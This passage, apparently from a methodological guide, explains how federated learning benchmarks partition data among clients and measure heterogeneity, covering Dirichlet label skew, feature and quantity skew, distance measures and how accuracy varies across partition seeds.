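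### How the code treats small clients

Diao and Li's code follows the class-by-class recipe but adds two rules that the paper doesn't describe. Before sharing out a class, the code excludes every client that already has at least the average number of examples, $n/K$, and rescales the other clients' proportions. After the last class, if any client has fewer than ten examples, the code discards the whole partition and draws again, with no limit on attempts.

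The size rule caps a client at about the average plus one whole class, but it makes the result depend on the order of the classes. In the example above, the average is 100 images and the rule never applies, because all three clients are below 100 when the code reaches class C. If the code had taken class C before class B, client 1 would already have 130 images and would get none of B. The clients would finish with 130, 93 and 77 images, and client 1 would have two classes instead of three.

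Flower's *Source code for flwr_datasets.partitioner.dirichlet_partitioner* (2024) offers the same size rule but leaves it off by default. The formula above therefore fits Flower's default but not NIID-Bench, and the two can produce different clients at the same alpha. According to Flower's documentation, Yurochkin and colleagues used the rule in their code without mentioning it in their paper. According to a comment in the code, the rule can make splits sparser than expected from alpha, especially for classes late in the order. The rule also does not make client sizes equal. In Flower's example with ten MNIST clients, alpha = 0.5 and the rule on, sizes range from 2,134 to 10,235 images. Their coefficient of variation is 0.41, close to the 0.39 that the formula gives without the rule.

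Redrawing the split until every client has at least ten examples is common. OpenFL also defaults to a minimum of ten, and EasyFL uses a similar loop. Flower stops with an error after ten failed retries. The Vector Institute's *Source code for fl4health.utils.partitioners* instead has an optional minimum for each label.

With ten clients on CIFAR-10, redrawing is rare even at alpha = 0.1. With 100 clients at the same alpha and no size rule, a rough calculation from the Dirichlet distribution gives an average of nearly two clients per draw with fewer than ten images. Only about one draw in six would meet the ten-image minimum, and roughly one seed in seven would end in Flower's error. At alpha = 0.05, about ten clients per draw would fall short, so Flower would practically always stop with an error.

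Redrawing a partition until every client has a minimum number of images discards the most unequal partitions, so the test at low alpha is milder than it would be without redrawing. This bias grows with the number of clients. Reporting the minimum and the number of discarded draws shows how strong the selection was. Lowering the minimum reduces the bias, but a client with only a few images may not fill a batch or provide a usable test set.

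Setting a random seed can also distort the split. FedArtML resets a user's seed before dividing each class among clients, so on a dataset with classes of equal size, such as CIFAR-10, every class gets the same Dirichlet draw. Without the size rule, which FedArtML also applies, all clients would have the same class mix and differ only in size. A table of counts by client and class would show this problem too.

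### Feature skew

NIID-Bench has six strategies, including the two for label skew described above. The table gives the benchmark's option names and the settings that Li and colleagues used in their main comparison.

| Skew | Strategy | Option in the code | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Fixed number of classes | `noniid-#label1`, `2`, `3` | k = 1, 2, 3 |
| Label | Each class shared out | `noniid-labeldir` | alpha = 0.5 |
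| Feature | Added noise | `homo` with `noise` | noise = 0.1 |
| Feature | Synthetic cube (FCUBE) | `real` | none |
| Feature | Split by writer (FEMNIST) | `real` | none |
| Quantity | Unequal sizes | `iid-diff-quantity` | alpha = 0.5 |

To make clients differ by added noise, the experimenter first splits the data randomly and equally. Client $i$ of $K$ then adds Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma i/K$ to its inputs, so the first client's images are almost clean and the last client's are the noisiest. At $\sigma=0.1$, the last client's noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, on pixel values between 0 and 1. But Diao and Li's code and FedArtML use the noise level as the standard deviation, which is then at most 0.1 at the same setting.

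Noise makes the clients differ, but it also makes the task harder for any model, so a drop in accuracy at higher $\sigma$ can come from either cause. Training the centralised baseline on the same noisy data shows how much of the drop comes from the harder task.

A second approach leaves the inputs unchanged and sorts them. FedArtML's histogram method works as follows:

1. Reduce each example to one number, such as the mean of its features.
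2. Cut these numbers into bins with equal counts, 20 by default.
3. Share out the examples among clients by a Dirichlet draw over the bins, with its own alpha.

FLGo's *Introduction to Data Heterogeneity* describes a similar split, which labels handwritten digits by pixel density and partitions them by that label. Such splits can also cause label skew. A 1 usually has less ink than an 8, so clients with low-density images will also have more 1s. Checking the class counts after the split shows how much label skew it introduced.

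NIID-Bench's other two feature splits have no severity setting. FCUBE consists of points in a cube that is divided into eight smaller cubes. Each of four clients gets the points from two opposite smaller cubes, so the clients cover different regions but have balanced labels. FEMNIST groups handwritten digits by writer and assigns the writers to clients at random, which makes it a naturally split dataset.

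### Quantity skew

The usual recipe draws one vector of client sizes, $q\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha,\dots,\alpha)$, and gives client $k$ a random share $q_k$ of the data. The size formula still applies, with $N=1$:

$$\mathrm{CV}=\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{K\alpha+1}}.$$

Splitting a dataset among ten clients with sizes drawn from a Dirichlet distribution at alpha = 0.5 gives client sizes a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of 1.22. That is about three times the 0.39 that results from splitting each of ten equal-sized classes separately at the same alpha. Label skew at alpha = 0.1 makes client sizes about as uneven as a pure quantity split at alpha = 1.9.

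*Self-Supervised Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity for Label-Scarce Diatom Classification* (2026) uses this recipe for images of microscopic algae, with four clients and alphas of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The expected coefficients of variation range from 0.77 to 1.46. But the paper uses only one split per alpha, and with four clients a single draw can be far from the expected value.

Small clients need handling here as well, and FedArtML sets a minimum size of three times the number of classes. To enforce it, users can either redraw the sizes or raise small clients to the minimum and rescale all the sizes. Raising small clients makes the split more equal than the one originally drawn.

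FLGo instead draws client sizes from a log-normal distribution, where $\sigma$ controls the imbalance, and adjusts them until they add up to the dataset size. Before the adjustment, the coefficient of variation is $\sqrt{e^{\sigma^2}-1}$, which is 0.53 at $\sigma=0.5$ and 1.31 at $\sigma=1$. Reporting the coefficient of variation lets a reader compare the two methods.

### Splits by time or place

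If the dataset has a column for month, hospital or region, the class-by-class recipe works with that column in place of the label, using a separate Dirichlet draw to split each category among the clients. FedArtML calls this St-Dirichlet, and Dang and colleagues list it among current methods for making spatiotemporal splits.

Fewer categories make client sizes more unequal. Splitting four seasons of equal size among ten clients at alpha = 0.1, without a size rule, gives client sizes a coefficient of variation of 1.06. Labels may also follow the seasons or regions, so the class counts are worth checking. Because the split fixes each client's data before training, it cannot reproduce phones that are available only at certain hours, or data that change during training. To reproduce these effects, an experimenter has to control which clients take part in each round, or replace their data during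 training.

### Mixed skews

Li and colleagues combined recipes by applying one after the other. They split the classes among clients with a Dirichlet draw, then added noise client by client. FedAvg's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was slightly lower with both skews than with either alone. They also combined unequal sizes with noise. Their code has a `mixed` option that combines label skew with quantity skew.

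Dividing each class among clients creates both label skew and quantity skew, and a single alpha controls both. To control them separately, an experimenter can draw the client sizes first and then a class mix for each client. Flower's *InnerDirichletPartitioner* supports this by accepting a list of client sizes. The experimenter can then sweep label skew by varying alpha, or quantity skew by varying the sizes, while holding the other fixed. Very large clients with extreme class mixes will still use up some classes, which limits how severe both skews can be at once.

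Clients can also differ in how skewed they are. *Heterogeneity-Aware Client Selection Methodology For Efficient Federated Learning* (2026) describes a scheme with 100 clients in five groups of 20, each with its own alpha, so that some clients have balanced data and others only a few classes. In the class-by-class recipe, different alphas also give clients different amounts of data on average, because a client's expected share is its alpha divided by the sum of all the alphas. A client with alpha = 1 would get ten times as much data on average as one with alpha = 0.1, so the most skewed clients would also be the smallest. Flower accepts a list of alphas in this recipe, but its code warns that a very wide range can make the minimum client size hard to reach.

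## Measuring how different the clients are

Alpha alone does not measure severity, because how different the clients are also depends on the form of the Dirichlet draw, the number of classes and chance. Jimenez, Solans and colleagues found no consensus among researchers on how to quantify non-IID data, and Dang and colleagues ask experimenters to report a measure of the differences alongside the partitioning recipe. The simplest measure is the number of classes for which each client has many examples.

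### The effective number of classes

Let $q_1,\dots,q_N$ be a client's shares of the $N$ classes. The sum of squared shares, $\sum_c q_c^2$, is the chance that two random draws from the client (with replacement) have the same label. It equals 1 for a client with one class and $1/N$ for a client with equal shares of all $N$. Its inverse is an effective number of classes. A client with equal shares of four classes has an effective number of 4, and a client with 90% cats and 10% dogs has an effective number of 1/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2.

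For a Dirichlet draw with parameters $a_1,\dots,a_N$ that add up to $a_0$, the expected square of one share is

$$\mathbb{E}[q_c^2]=\frac{a_c(a_c+1)}{a_0(a_0+1)}.$$

In the first form of the draw, $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha,\dots,\alpha)$, every $a_c$ is $\alpha$ and $a_0=N\alpha$. Adding up the $N$ equal terms gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_c q_c^2\Big]=\frac{N\alpha(\alpha+1)}{N\alpha(N\alpha+1)}=\frac{\alpha+1}{N\alpha+1}.$$

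In the second form, the $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$ of Hsu and colleagues with a uniform $p$, every $a_c$ is $\alpha/N$ and $a_0=\alpha$, so the sum is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_c q_c^2\Big]=\frac{\alpha/N+1}{\alpha+1}.$$

The table gives the inverse of each.

| alpha | 10 classes, first form | 10 classes, second form | 100 classes, first form | 100 classes, second form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
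| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 10.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 34.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 50.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.5 | 91.0 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 99.0 | 50.5 |

The table shows the factor of $N$ between the two forms. On ten classes, 5.5 appears at alpha = 1 in the first form and at alpha = 10 in the second.

The same alpha also means different things on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At alpha = 0.1 in the first form, the effective number of classes rises from 1.8 on CIFAR-10 to 10 on CIFAR-100, while its share of all the classes falls from 18% to 10%.

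These figures are rough, because the inverse of an average is a little lower than the average of the inverses. They also assume that a client's data match its drawn mix. For the recipe that shares out each class among the clients, the first form is a good approximation when there are many clients and the classes are equal in size. This is because each client's shares of the classes are then almost independent gamma draws, and dividing such draws by their sum gives exactly $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha,\dots,\alpha)$. With ten clients, or with a rule that limits client sizes, computing the effective number from the table of image counts is safer.

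### Checking what papers say about alpha

The formulas can be used to check descriptions of severity. *FLIPS* (Bhope, Jayaram and colleagues, 2023), which presents a system that picks clients with dissimilar labels for each round, treats any alpha of 1 or more as IID. But it splits each class among the clients, so with ten equal classes a client at alpha = 1 has about 5.5 effective classes, while IID data would give it about ten. This error did not affect the experiments, which used alphas of 0.3 and 0.6, or about 3.1 and 4.4 effective classes.

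At alpha = 1, every possible class mix is equally likely, including very lopsided ones, and *Modality Alignment Meets Federated Broadcasting* (2024) interprets the draw this way. With ten classes, a client's most common class makes up 29% of its data on average, and its rarest makes up 1%. *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) describes the draw as "uniform across all classes", but it is uniform over the possible class mixes.

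Other descriptions of severity fit only one form. *Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence* (2026) calls alpha = 10 nearly IID and alpha = 1 moderate on Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes. These descriptions fit the first form, where the two settings give 9.2 and 5.5 effective classes. In the second form, the same settings give 5.5 and 1.8, which most readers would call moderate and severe.

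Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by choosing severity levels according to the measured Hellinger distance between clients, with targets of about 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With 30 clients on CIFAR-10, alpha = 1000 gave a distance of 0 and alpha = 0.03 gave 0.9. They write in one sentence that raising alpha makes the clients more diverse, which is backwards, but readers can spot the error from the printed distances.

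### Distances between two class mixes

The effective number describes one client alone. Two clients that each hold half cats and half dogs have two effective classes apiece and identical label mixes. Two others, one with cats and dogs and one with ships and trucks, also have two effective classes apiece but share nothing. A distance compares the mixes directly. The four most common ones, for mixes $p$ and $q$, are:

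- **Total variation distance**: $\tfrac12\sum_c|p_c-q_c|$, the share of one client's examples that would have to change class to match the other's mix.
- **Hellinger distance**: $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_c(\sqrt{p_c}-\sqrt{q_c})^2}$.
- **Jensen-Shannon divergence**: $\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q,m)$, where $m$ is the average of the two mixes and $\mathrm{KL}(p,m)=\sum_c p_c\log(p_c/m_c)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.
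- **Earth mover's distance**: the lowest total cost of turning one mix into the other, given a cost for moving a unit of probability from each class to each other class.

With three classes, one client might have the class mix (0.5, 0.5, 0) and another (0, 0.5, 0.5). The square roots of their shares differ by 0.71, 0 and 0.71, so the Hellinger distance is $\sqrt{(0.5+0+0.5)/2}$, or 0.71. The total variation distance is 0.5. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each client with their average mix of (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), is 0.5 with base-2 logarithms or 0.35 with natural ones, so a paper needs to state the base. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two clients is infinite because each has a class that the other lacks.

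The measures do not treat all changes alike.

| Mixes | Total variation | Hellinger | Jensen-Shannon (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

In the last two rows, a tenth of the data changes class. The Hellinger distance is more than twice as large when the change introduces a class that the other client lacks, so it is a reasonable choice for label skew, where missing classes matter a great deal.

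The earth mover's distance depends on the cost assigned to exchanging one class for another. If every exchange costs 1, it equals the total variation distance, which is 0.5 in the first example. Papers that leave out the factor of one half get 1.0 for the same clients. If the first and third classes are cats and dogs, and exchanging them costs only 0.2, the earth mover's distance drops to 0.1 while the other three measures stay the same.

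### One number for a whole partition

Differences can be measured between pairs of clients, of which there are 4,950 among 100 clients, or between each client and the whole dataset. *Dynamic Clustering for Personalized Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Edge Devices* (2025) averages the Kullback-Leibler divergence over all pairs of 50 clients. When clients lack some classes, the zeros must be smoothed to keep this average finite, and the amount of smoothing affects the result. *Capacity Confounds and Coverage Guarantees in Adaptive Sub-model Federated Learning* (2026) instead measures the total variation distance between each client's class mix and that of the whole dataset.

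These two approaches have different maximum values. Suppose 30 clients hold one class each, with three clients per class. Two clients with different classes are at distance 1 in both total variation and Hellinger, and 93% of pairs have different classes, so the pairwise average is 0.93. The distance from each client to the overall mix is 0.90 in total variation and 0.83 in Hellinger. The 0.9 that Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and colleagues report is too large to be a Hellinger distance from the overall mix. As a pairwise average, it would put their most severe level close to one class per client.

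Even random splits have nonzero scores because of sampling noise. A client with 500 random CIFAR-10 images has an expected total variation distance of about 0.05 from the uniform class mix, and a client with 50 images about 0.17. A split with many small clients will therefore look more skewed than one with a few large clients, even at the same alpha. Measuring an IID split with the same client sizes gives the baseline.

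As with accuracy, the average can weight clients equally or by data size. Weighting by size matches each client's influence in FedAvg. Values for different kinds of skew are not comparable. Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and colleagues set their levels of quantity skew at Hellinger distances of 0, 0.10 and 0.17, which would all be mild on their label-skew scale.

With partial participation, the mix of clients in each round also matters. If 100 clients hold one class each, with ten clients per class, and ten clients train per round, each round covers about 6.7 of the ten classes on average. If all 100 train, every round covers all ten classes, although the distances between clients are the same.

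### What label distances miss

#### Similarity between classes

Label distances usually treat a cat as being as different from a dog as from a truck. Morafah, Vahidian and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning*, argue that this misjudges severity, and propose a measure based on the images themselves:

1. Put the images of a class into a matrix, one image per column.
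2. Use a singular value decomposition to find the few directions, typically two or three, that capture most of the variation among them.
3. Compute the smallest angle between the directions of one class and those of another. A small angle means similar classes, and 90 degrees means that they have no directions in common.

When each class is represented by three directions, the angle between trousers and dresses in Fashion-MNIST is 22 degrees, and the angle between trousers and bags is 52 degrees. Grouping the CIFAR-10 classes by the angles between them separates the six animals from the four vehicles. A harder split based on this grouping gives each client two classes from the same group.

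All the paper's measures show that this split is more severe. The earth mover's distance, averaged over 100 clients, was 0.04 for the IID split, 0.17 for an ordinary two-class split and 0.29 for the grouped split. These values cannot come from comparing labels with every pair of different classes set 1 apart, because clients with two random classes out of ten would then be about 0.8 apart. The paper also says that smaller values mean more similar clients on every measure, but its third measure, centered kernel alignment, is a similarity score and falls from 0.94 to 0.83 as the clients become less alike.

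FedAvg's average accuracy on clients' own data dropped from 88.2% on the IID split to 83.6% on the ordinary two-class split and 75.5% on the grouped one. The last drop is weaker evidence than it looks, since telling a cat from a dog is harder than telling a cat from a truck. Their comparison with local-only training on CIFAR-10 separates the two effects (accuracy in percent):

| Split | Local-only | Fine-tuned FedAvg | Margin |
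|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes from anywhere | 83.62 | 83.46 | -0.16 |
| Two classes from one group | 75.68 | 77.02 | 1.34 |
| Dirichlet, alpha = 0.5 | 48.45 | 53.31 | 4.86 |
| Dirichlet within one group, alpha = 0.5 | 43.44 | 43.43 | -0.01 |

In the two-class case, local-only training lost as much accuracy as FedAvg did, so harder local tasks can explain the whole drop. The Dirichlet case supports the argument better, because grouping the classes removed the benefit of federation.

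They also trained pairs of clients together. A client with ships and trucks scored 83.2% alone, 83.4% with a partner that had planes and cars, and 82.4% with a partner that had trucks and birds. A label distance ranks the second partner closer to the client because they share a class, even though the first partner gave the higher score. This pattern is suggestive, but the differences are at most one percentage point, and the paper doesn't report how much these scores vary between runs. In its comparison of methods, standard deviations are often about one point.

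The angle also misses some differences between clients. It is only 6 degrees between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, although images of digits are of little use to a model that recognises animals and vehicles. It depends on the images and not on the labels clients give them, so it cannot detect concept shift.

#### Feature differences

Clients with identical class mixes have a label distance of zero, however much their images differ. *Measuring Heterogeneity in Machine Learning with Distributed Energy Distance* (2025) measures feature differences with the energy distance. If $X$ and $X'$ are random examples from one client and $Y$ and $Y'$ from another, it is

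$$2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert.$$

The energy distance between two clients is twice the average distance between an example from one client and an example from the other, minus the average distance between examples within each client. It is zero only if the two clients have the same distribution.

Clients can also differ in how a feature relates to the label. *FedDiverse* (2025) therefore scores each client's data separately for class imbalance, for imbalance in another attribute such as the background, and for spurious correlation between the label and that attribute. The correlation score is $2I(Y;A)/(H(Y)+H(A))$ and ranges from 0 to 1, where $I$ is the mutual information between label $Y$ and attribute $A$, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly a variable is spread.

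Suppose one client has cows on grass and camels on sand, and another has cows on sand and camels on grass, all in equal numbers. Both clients have the same label mix and the same background mix, but each has a correlation score of 1. The score on the pooled data is 0, so the difference shows up only in the per-client scores. The method requires knowing the attribute, which most image datasets do not record.

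#### Differences between gradients

Client drift comes from differences between the clients' gradients, the directions in which their losses change, so theorists measure those directly. Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, use a standard assumption of this kind:

$$\sum_k p_k\lVert\nabla F_k(w)\rVert^2\le H^2+B^2\lVert\nabla f(w)\rVert^2,$$

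where $p_k$ is client $k$'s weight and $H$ and $B$ are constants. Identical clients satisfy it with $H=0$ and $B=1$. In the earlier example with losses $\tfrac12w^2$ and $2(w-10)^2$, the best shared model is at $w=8$. There the average gradient is zero, but the clients' own gradients are 8 and -8, so $H$ must be at least 8.

This measure covers every kind of skew, but it requires a model, and its value changes as the model trains. Measures based on trained networks have the same limitation. *Detecting Atypical Clients* compares how each client's model and the global model arrange the inputs internally. In the first rounds, divergence was high for every client at every alpha because the networks were still close to their random starting points. Alpha = 0.1 stood out only in later rounds, with higher divergence and a few clients that stayed far from the rest.

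Clients' model updates can also differ for reasons other than their data. In systems where clients train smaller or larger parts of a shared model, *Capacity Confounds* compares the divergence of the clients' updates with their true label distances, which it reconstructs from the partition seeds. The divergence did not recover the label distances. On both CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, using the divergence to choose the size of each client's part worked no better than assigning sizes at random with the same total budget.

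### Which measures predict lost accuracy

When severity is varied on a single dataset, many measures track accuracy closely. *Dynamic Clustering* found that as the average pairwise divergence rose, the global model's accuracy fell and the spread between clients' accuracies widened.

The most systematic comparison is by Mafuz and Silva (2026), in *Task2vec Readiness*. They fed each client's data through a network pretrained on other images and recorded how sensitive the network's predictions were to each filter. This gave one vector per client, which reflects both images and labels. Their "cohesion" score is the average cosine similarity between clients' vectors. They computed it before training FedAvg for 20 rounds on four datasets, with 10 or 20 clients, and compared it with the average entropy of the clients' labels.

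For each dataset and number of clients, Mafuz and Silva correlated the scores with final performance across the heterogeneity levels. The Dirichlet splits used eight alphas from 0.05 to 5. Correlations ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 for cohesion and from 0.73 to 0.98 for label entropy. They conclude that their vectors give the stronger signal. But when they correlated ranks instead of values, label entropy did as well as cohesion in seven of the eight cases and better in the eighth. Label entropy is computed from class counts, so a table of those counts was enough to order the levels of a label-skew sweep.

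High correlations are easy to get in this design because accuracy generally rises with alpha. Any score that also rises with alpha, including alpha itself, will correlate with accuracy. A stricter test would be to draw many partitions at the same alpha and check whether the score predicts which ones give lower accuracy.

One of their scores, "density", failed, with correlations ranging from -0.88 to 0.60. It measures how tightly the vectors cluster relative to the median distance between them. Dividing by the median removes the overall spread, so density stays the same even if all the clients move twice as far apart.

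*Federated Learning for Malware Image Classification under Data Heterogeneity* (2026) comes closer to the stricter test because it looks for differences within each alpha. It correlated accuracy with the make-up of each round's participants over 100 rounds and five runs. In most settings, the participants' class entropy had the strongest and most consistent positive correlation with accuracy, while the total number of examples often had a negative one. Each round starts from the previous round's model, so the 500 data points carry less information than 500 independent ones would.

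There is less evidence across datasets. *Pre-Deployment Complexity Estimation for Federated Perception Systems* (2026) combines dataset complexity and client heterogeneity into one score, and reports a correlation of -0.92 between that score and average accuracy on variants of MNIST. A harder dataset lowers accuracy even when the data are pooled, so the score is better suited to predicting a federation's accuracy than to measuring how much accuracy is lost because clients differ. Measuring that loss would require a score that predicts the gap to the centralised baseline.

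A single label distance also captures only part of how clients differ. *Efficient Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Data and Adaptive Dropout* (2025) compared the Jensen-Shannon divergence with a measure based on the gap between global and local losses. The paper calls their correlation of 0.55 over 100 points strong, but at that level one measure explains only about 30% of the variance in the other.

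Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Data Heterogeneity Evaluation Approaches for Personalized Federated Learning*, compared six measures by a different criterion, the performance of the models trained with them. They tested six personalised methods on eight datasets, each method using one measure to decide which clients should learn from each other. No measure was best in every setting, but cosine similarity between clients' models came first most often under label skew. Under feature skew, the best was usually a compact summary of each client's data, built by hashing similar examples into the same bins.

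The methods differ in more than their measures, so these scores don't show which measure is better. On CIFAR-10 at alpha = 0.5, the method based on cosine similarity reached 64.7% and the one based on Jensen-Shannon divergence reached 45.8%, but the training procedure could explain the gap. The benchmark is more useful for comparing computation time. On CIFAR-10, the comparisons took about 6 seconds with the cosine method and 124 seconds with the Jensen-Shannon method, which was slower because it compared images as well as labels. Computing the Shapley value, which estimates each client's contribution by training with different groups of clients, took over 5,400 seconds.

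## Choosing severity levels and repeating the split

The number of training runs in a severity test is methods × severity levels × partitions per level × runs per partition. Five methods at six levels, with five partitions per level and three runs per partition, require 450 runs, so an experimenter has to decide which of these numbers to keep small.

### Which levels researchers use

*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) lists the splits used in papers at leading conferences from 2020 to 2026. The Dirichlet alphas run from 0.01 to 10,000, but most papers use a small part of this range. Fourteen of the listed papers used 0.1, twelve used 0.5 and nine used 1. Only three used 0.01, and six used values above 1.

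The review calls alphas up to 0.1 extreme, 0.1 to 0.3 strongly non-IID, 0.3 to 1 moderate, and 100 or more nearly IID. The most popular value, 0.1, falls on the border between extreme and strong. *FedSCAM* (Rahil, Ahmad and Asif, 2025) calls 0.1 extreme, 0.5 moderate and 1 mild. It also uses 1 as an IID-like check, although an alpha of 1 is far from IID on ten classes. It later describes 0.1 as a "low-heterogeneity regime" when explaining why one component of its method did not help at that level.

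These names are also a poor guide to accuracy. In the results that Nguyen and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10, accuracy at alphas up to 0.1 ranges from 40% to 97%, while the nearly IID results are all close to 85%. Some of the high scores at low alpha come from personalised methods, which benefit from easier local tasks. A level is clearer with its measured severity beside it, such as "alpha = 0.1, 1.8 effective classes out of 10".

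### Spacing the levels

Alpha levels that grow by a constant factor cover more of the severity range with fewer runs than equally spaced levels do. On a ten-class dataset, six levels that grow by a factor of about three (0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10) give clients about 1.3, 1.8, 3.1, 5.5, 7.8 and 9.2 effective classes. Ten equally spaced levels from 0.1 to 1.0 cover only 1.8 to 5.5 effective classes, with none in the milder half of the range.

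The experimenter can also start from the severity and work back to alpha. When each client's mix comes from $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha,\dots,\alpha)$ over $N$ classes, the effective number of classes is roughly $m=(N\alpha+1)/(\alpha+1)$. Solving for alpha gives

$$\alpha=\frac{m-1}{N-m}.$$

In Hsu's form, alpha is $N$ times this.

| Effective classes as a share of all classes | alpha, 10 classes | alpha, 100 classes |
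|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 60% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 8.9 |

Matching the share of classes per client across CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 requires similar alphas, except at the severe end, but matching the number of classes requires different ones. For example, clients have two effective classes at an alpha of 0.125 on CIFAR-10 but about 0.01 on CIFAR-100. The experimenter has to choose whether to match the share or the number, and then check the actual partitions, since the formula gives only a rough average.

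Accuracy does not fall evenly as severity rises, so evenly spaced levels are only a starting point. Rahil and colleagues tested 13 methods on CIFAR-10 with ten clients at three alphas. FedAvg scored 71.2% at alpha = 1, 69.7% at 0.5 and 50.4% at 0.1. Nearly all of the loss happened between 0.5 and 0.1, but they tested no level in between, so a reader can't tell whether accuracy fell steadily or dropped sharply. Testing at 0.2 and 0.3 would have been more informative than testing at 1.

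A short pilot with FedAvg on a coarse grid can find this steep part, where one or two extra levels belong. The pilot should leave out the new method, because levels chosen where it does well would favour it. Three or four levels between the two end points are usually enough. Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used five levels in total.

### Why the sweep needs both end points

The IID split shows a method's accuracy before any heterogeneity is added. Without it, a method that scores 60% at every non-IID level looks robust, even if FedAvg reaches 85% on IID data.

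Including easy levels in the sweep also reveals methods that trade accuracy on easy data for stability on hard data. Peng and colleagues describe such a tradeoff in federated LoRA, which fine-tunes a large pretrained model by training only small added matrices. One variant, FFA-LoRA, keeps one matrix in each pair fixed so that the clients' updates combine better. This can help under severe skew but lowers performance on IID data, so a sweep with only severe levels would show the gain but not the loss.

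A random split is a better choice for the IID end of the severity range than a Dirichlet split with a large alpha. In Hsu's form of the Dirichlet split, even alpha = 100 gives a CIFAR-100 client an effective number of classes of only about 50.

A sweep that stops before the most severe splits can miss the damage. Nguyen and colleagues collected a series of results, probably all from one paper, that used ResNet-50 and 40 of 200 clients per round. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 66.3% at alpha = 0.5, 61.2% at alpha = 0.1, and 18.5% when each client held only one or two classes. On Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 44.3%, 43.1% and 4.3%. A Tiny ImageNet sweep that ended at alpha = 0.1 would have found almost no effect. With 200 classes, a client at that alpha still has about 19 effective classes.

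For the most severe level, giving each client a fixed number of classes is often more practical than using a tiny alpha, which forces many redraws. If no method beats guessing at that level, the comparison has to use the next milder one.

### How much one redraw can change

Once the levels are set, the experimenter has to choose the partitions, and a single alpha can produce very different ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *FedGPS* by splitting CIFAR-10 among ten clients five times at alpha = 0.1, changing only the partition seed, and running 14 methods on all five partitions. Each run trained a ResNet-18 for 500 rounds, with half the clients training for one local epoch in each round.

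The paper's own method, FedGPS, gives every client the same artificial dataset of random noise, with a different distribution for each class. It also adjusts each local step using the other clients' latest updates. VHL, an earlier method, also trains clients on shared artificial data. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the methods.

| Partition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
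| FedAvg | 84.2 | 79.1 | 80.6 | 68.6 | 65.9 | 75.7 |
| FedProx | 86.1 | 83.1 | 82.4 | 76.6 | 68.8 | 79.4 |
| SCAFFOLD | 82.4 | 80.8 | 79.1 | 71.8 | 68.4 | 76.5 |
| VHL | 89.1 | 87.2 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 81.1 | 85.7 |
| FedGPS | 90.3 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 85.1 | 82.0 | 86.7 |

FedAvg's accuracy ranges over 18 points at the same alpha, which is larger than most of the differences papers report between methods. This is plausibly because, with ten clients at alpha = 0.1, one client often holds most of a class, so the result depends on which classes end up on the same client and how often the clients holding them take part.

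The spread in accuracy across partitions depends on the dataset and the number of clients. The next table gives the lowest and highest accuracy of FedAvg over five partitions at alpha = 0.1, with the standard deviation in brackets. In the runs with 100 clients, 10 took part in each round.

| Dataset | 10 clients | 100 clients |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.9 to 84.2 (8.0) | 39.4 to 57.6 (7.5) |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.5 to 70.6 (1.5) | 33.2 to 44.7 (4.6) |
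| SVHN | 85.6 to 92.7 (3.0) | 91.1 to 91.9 (0.4) |

With ten clients, the spread on CIFAR-100 is a fifth of the spread on CIFAR-10. Random variation has more opportunity to average out over 100 classes than over ten, although Yang and colleagues also used a larger network, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-100. Adding clients reduced the spread on SVHN and increased it on CIFAR-100. No simple rule predicts the spread, so researchers have to measure it in each experiment.

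Scores can vary more between partitions when skew is greater. At alpha = 0.05 with ten clients on CIFAR-10, FedAvg scored 75.3% on one partition and 45.6% on another. The 75.3% is higher than FedAvg's scores on two of the five partitions at alpha = 0.1, so an experimenter who drew one partition per level could see accuracy rise by nine points as skew increases. The ranking also changed, with FedAvg beating SCAFFOLD by 28.6 points on the first alpha = 0.05 partition and losing to it by 5.6 on the second.

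### Comparing methods on the same partitions

FedProx averaged 79.4% over the five CIFAR-10 partitions with ten clients, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points, and FedAvg averaged 75.7% with a standard deviation of 8.0. These ranges overlap so much that the difference looks like noise. But both methods ran on the same partitions, and partitions that were hard for one were hard for the other. The correlation between their scores is 0.95. A paired comparison uses this by taking the difference on each partition first:

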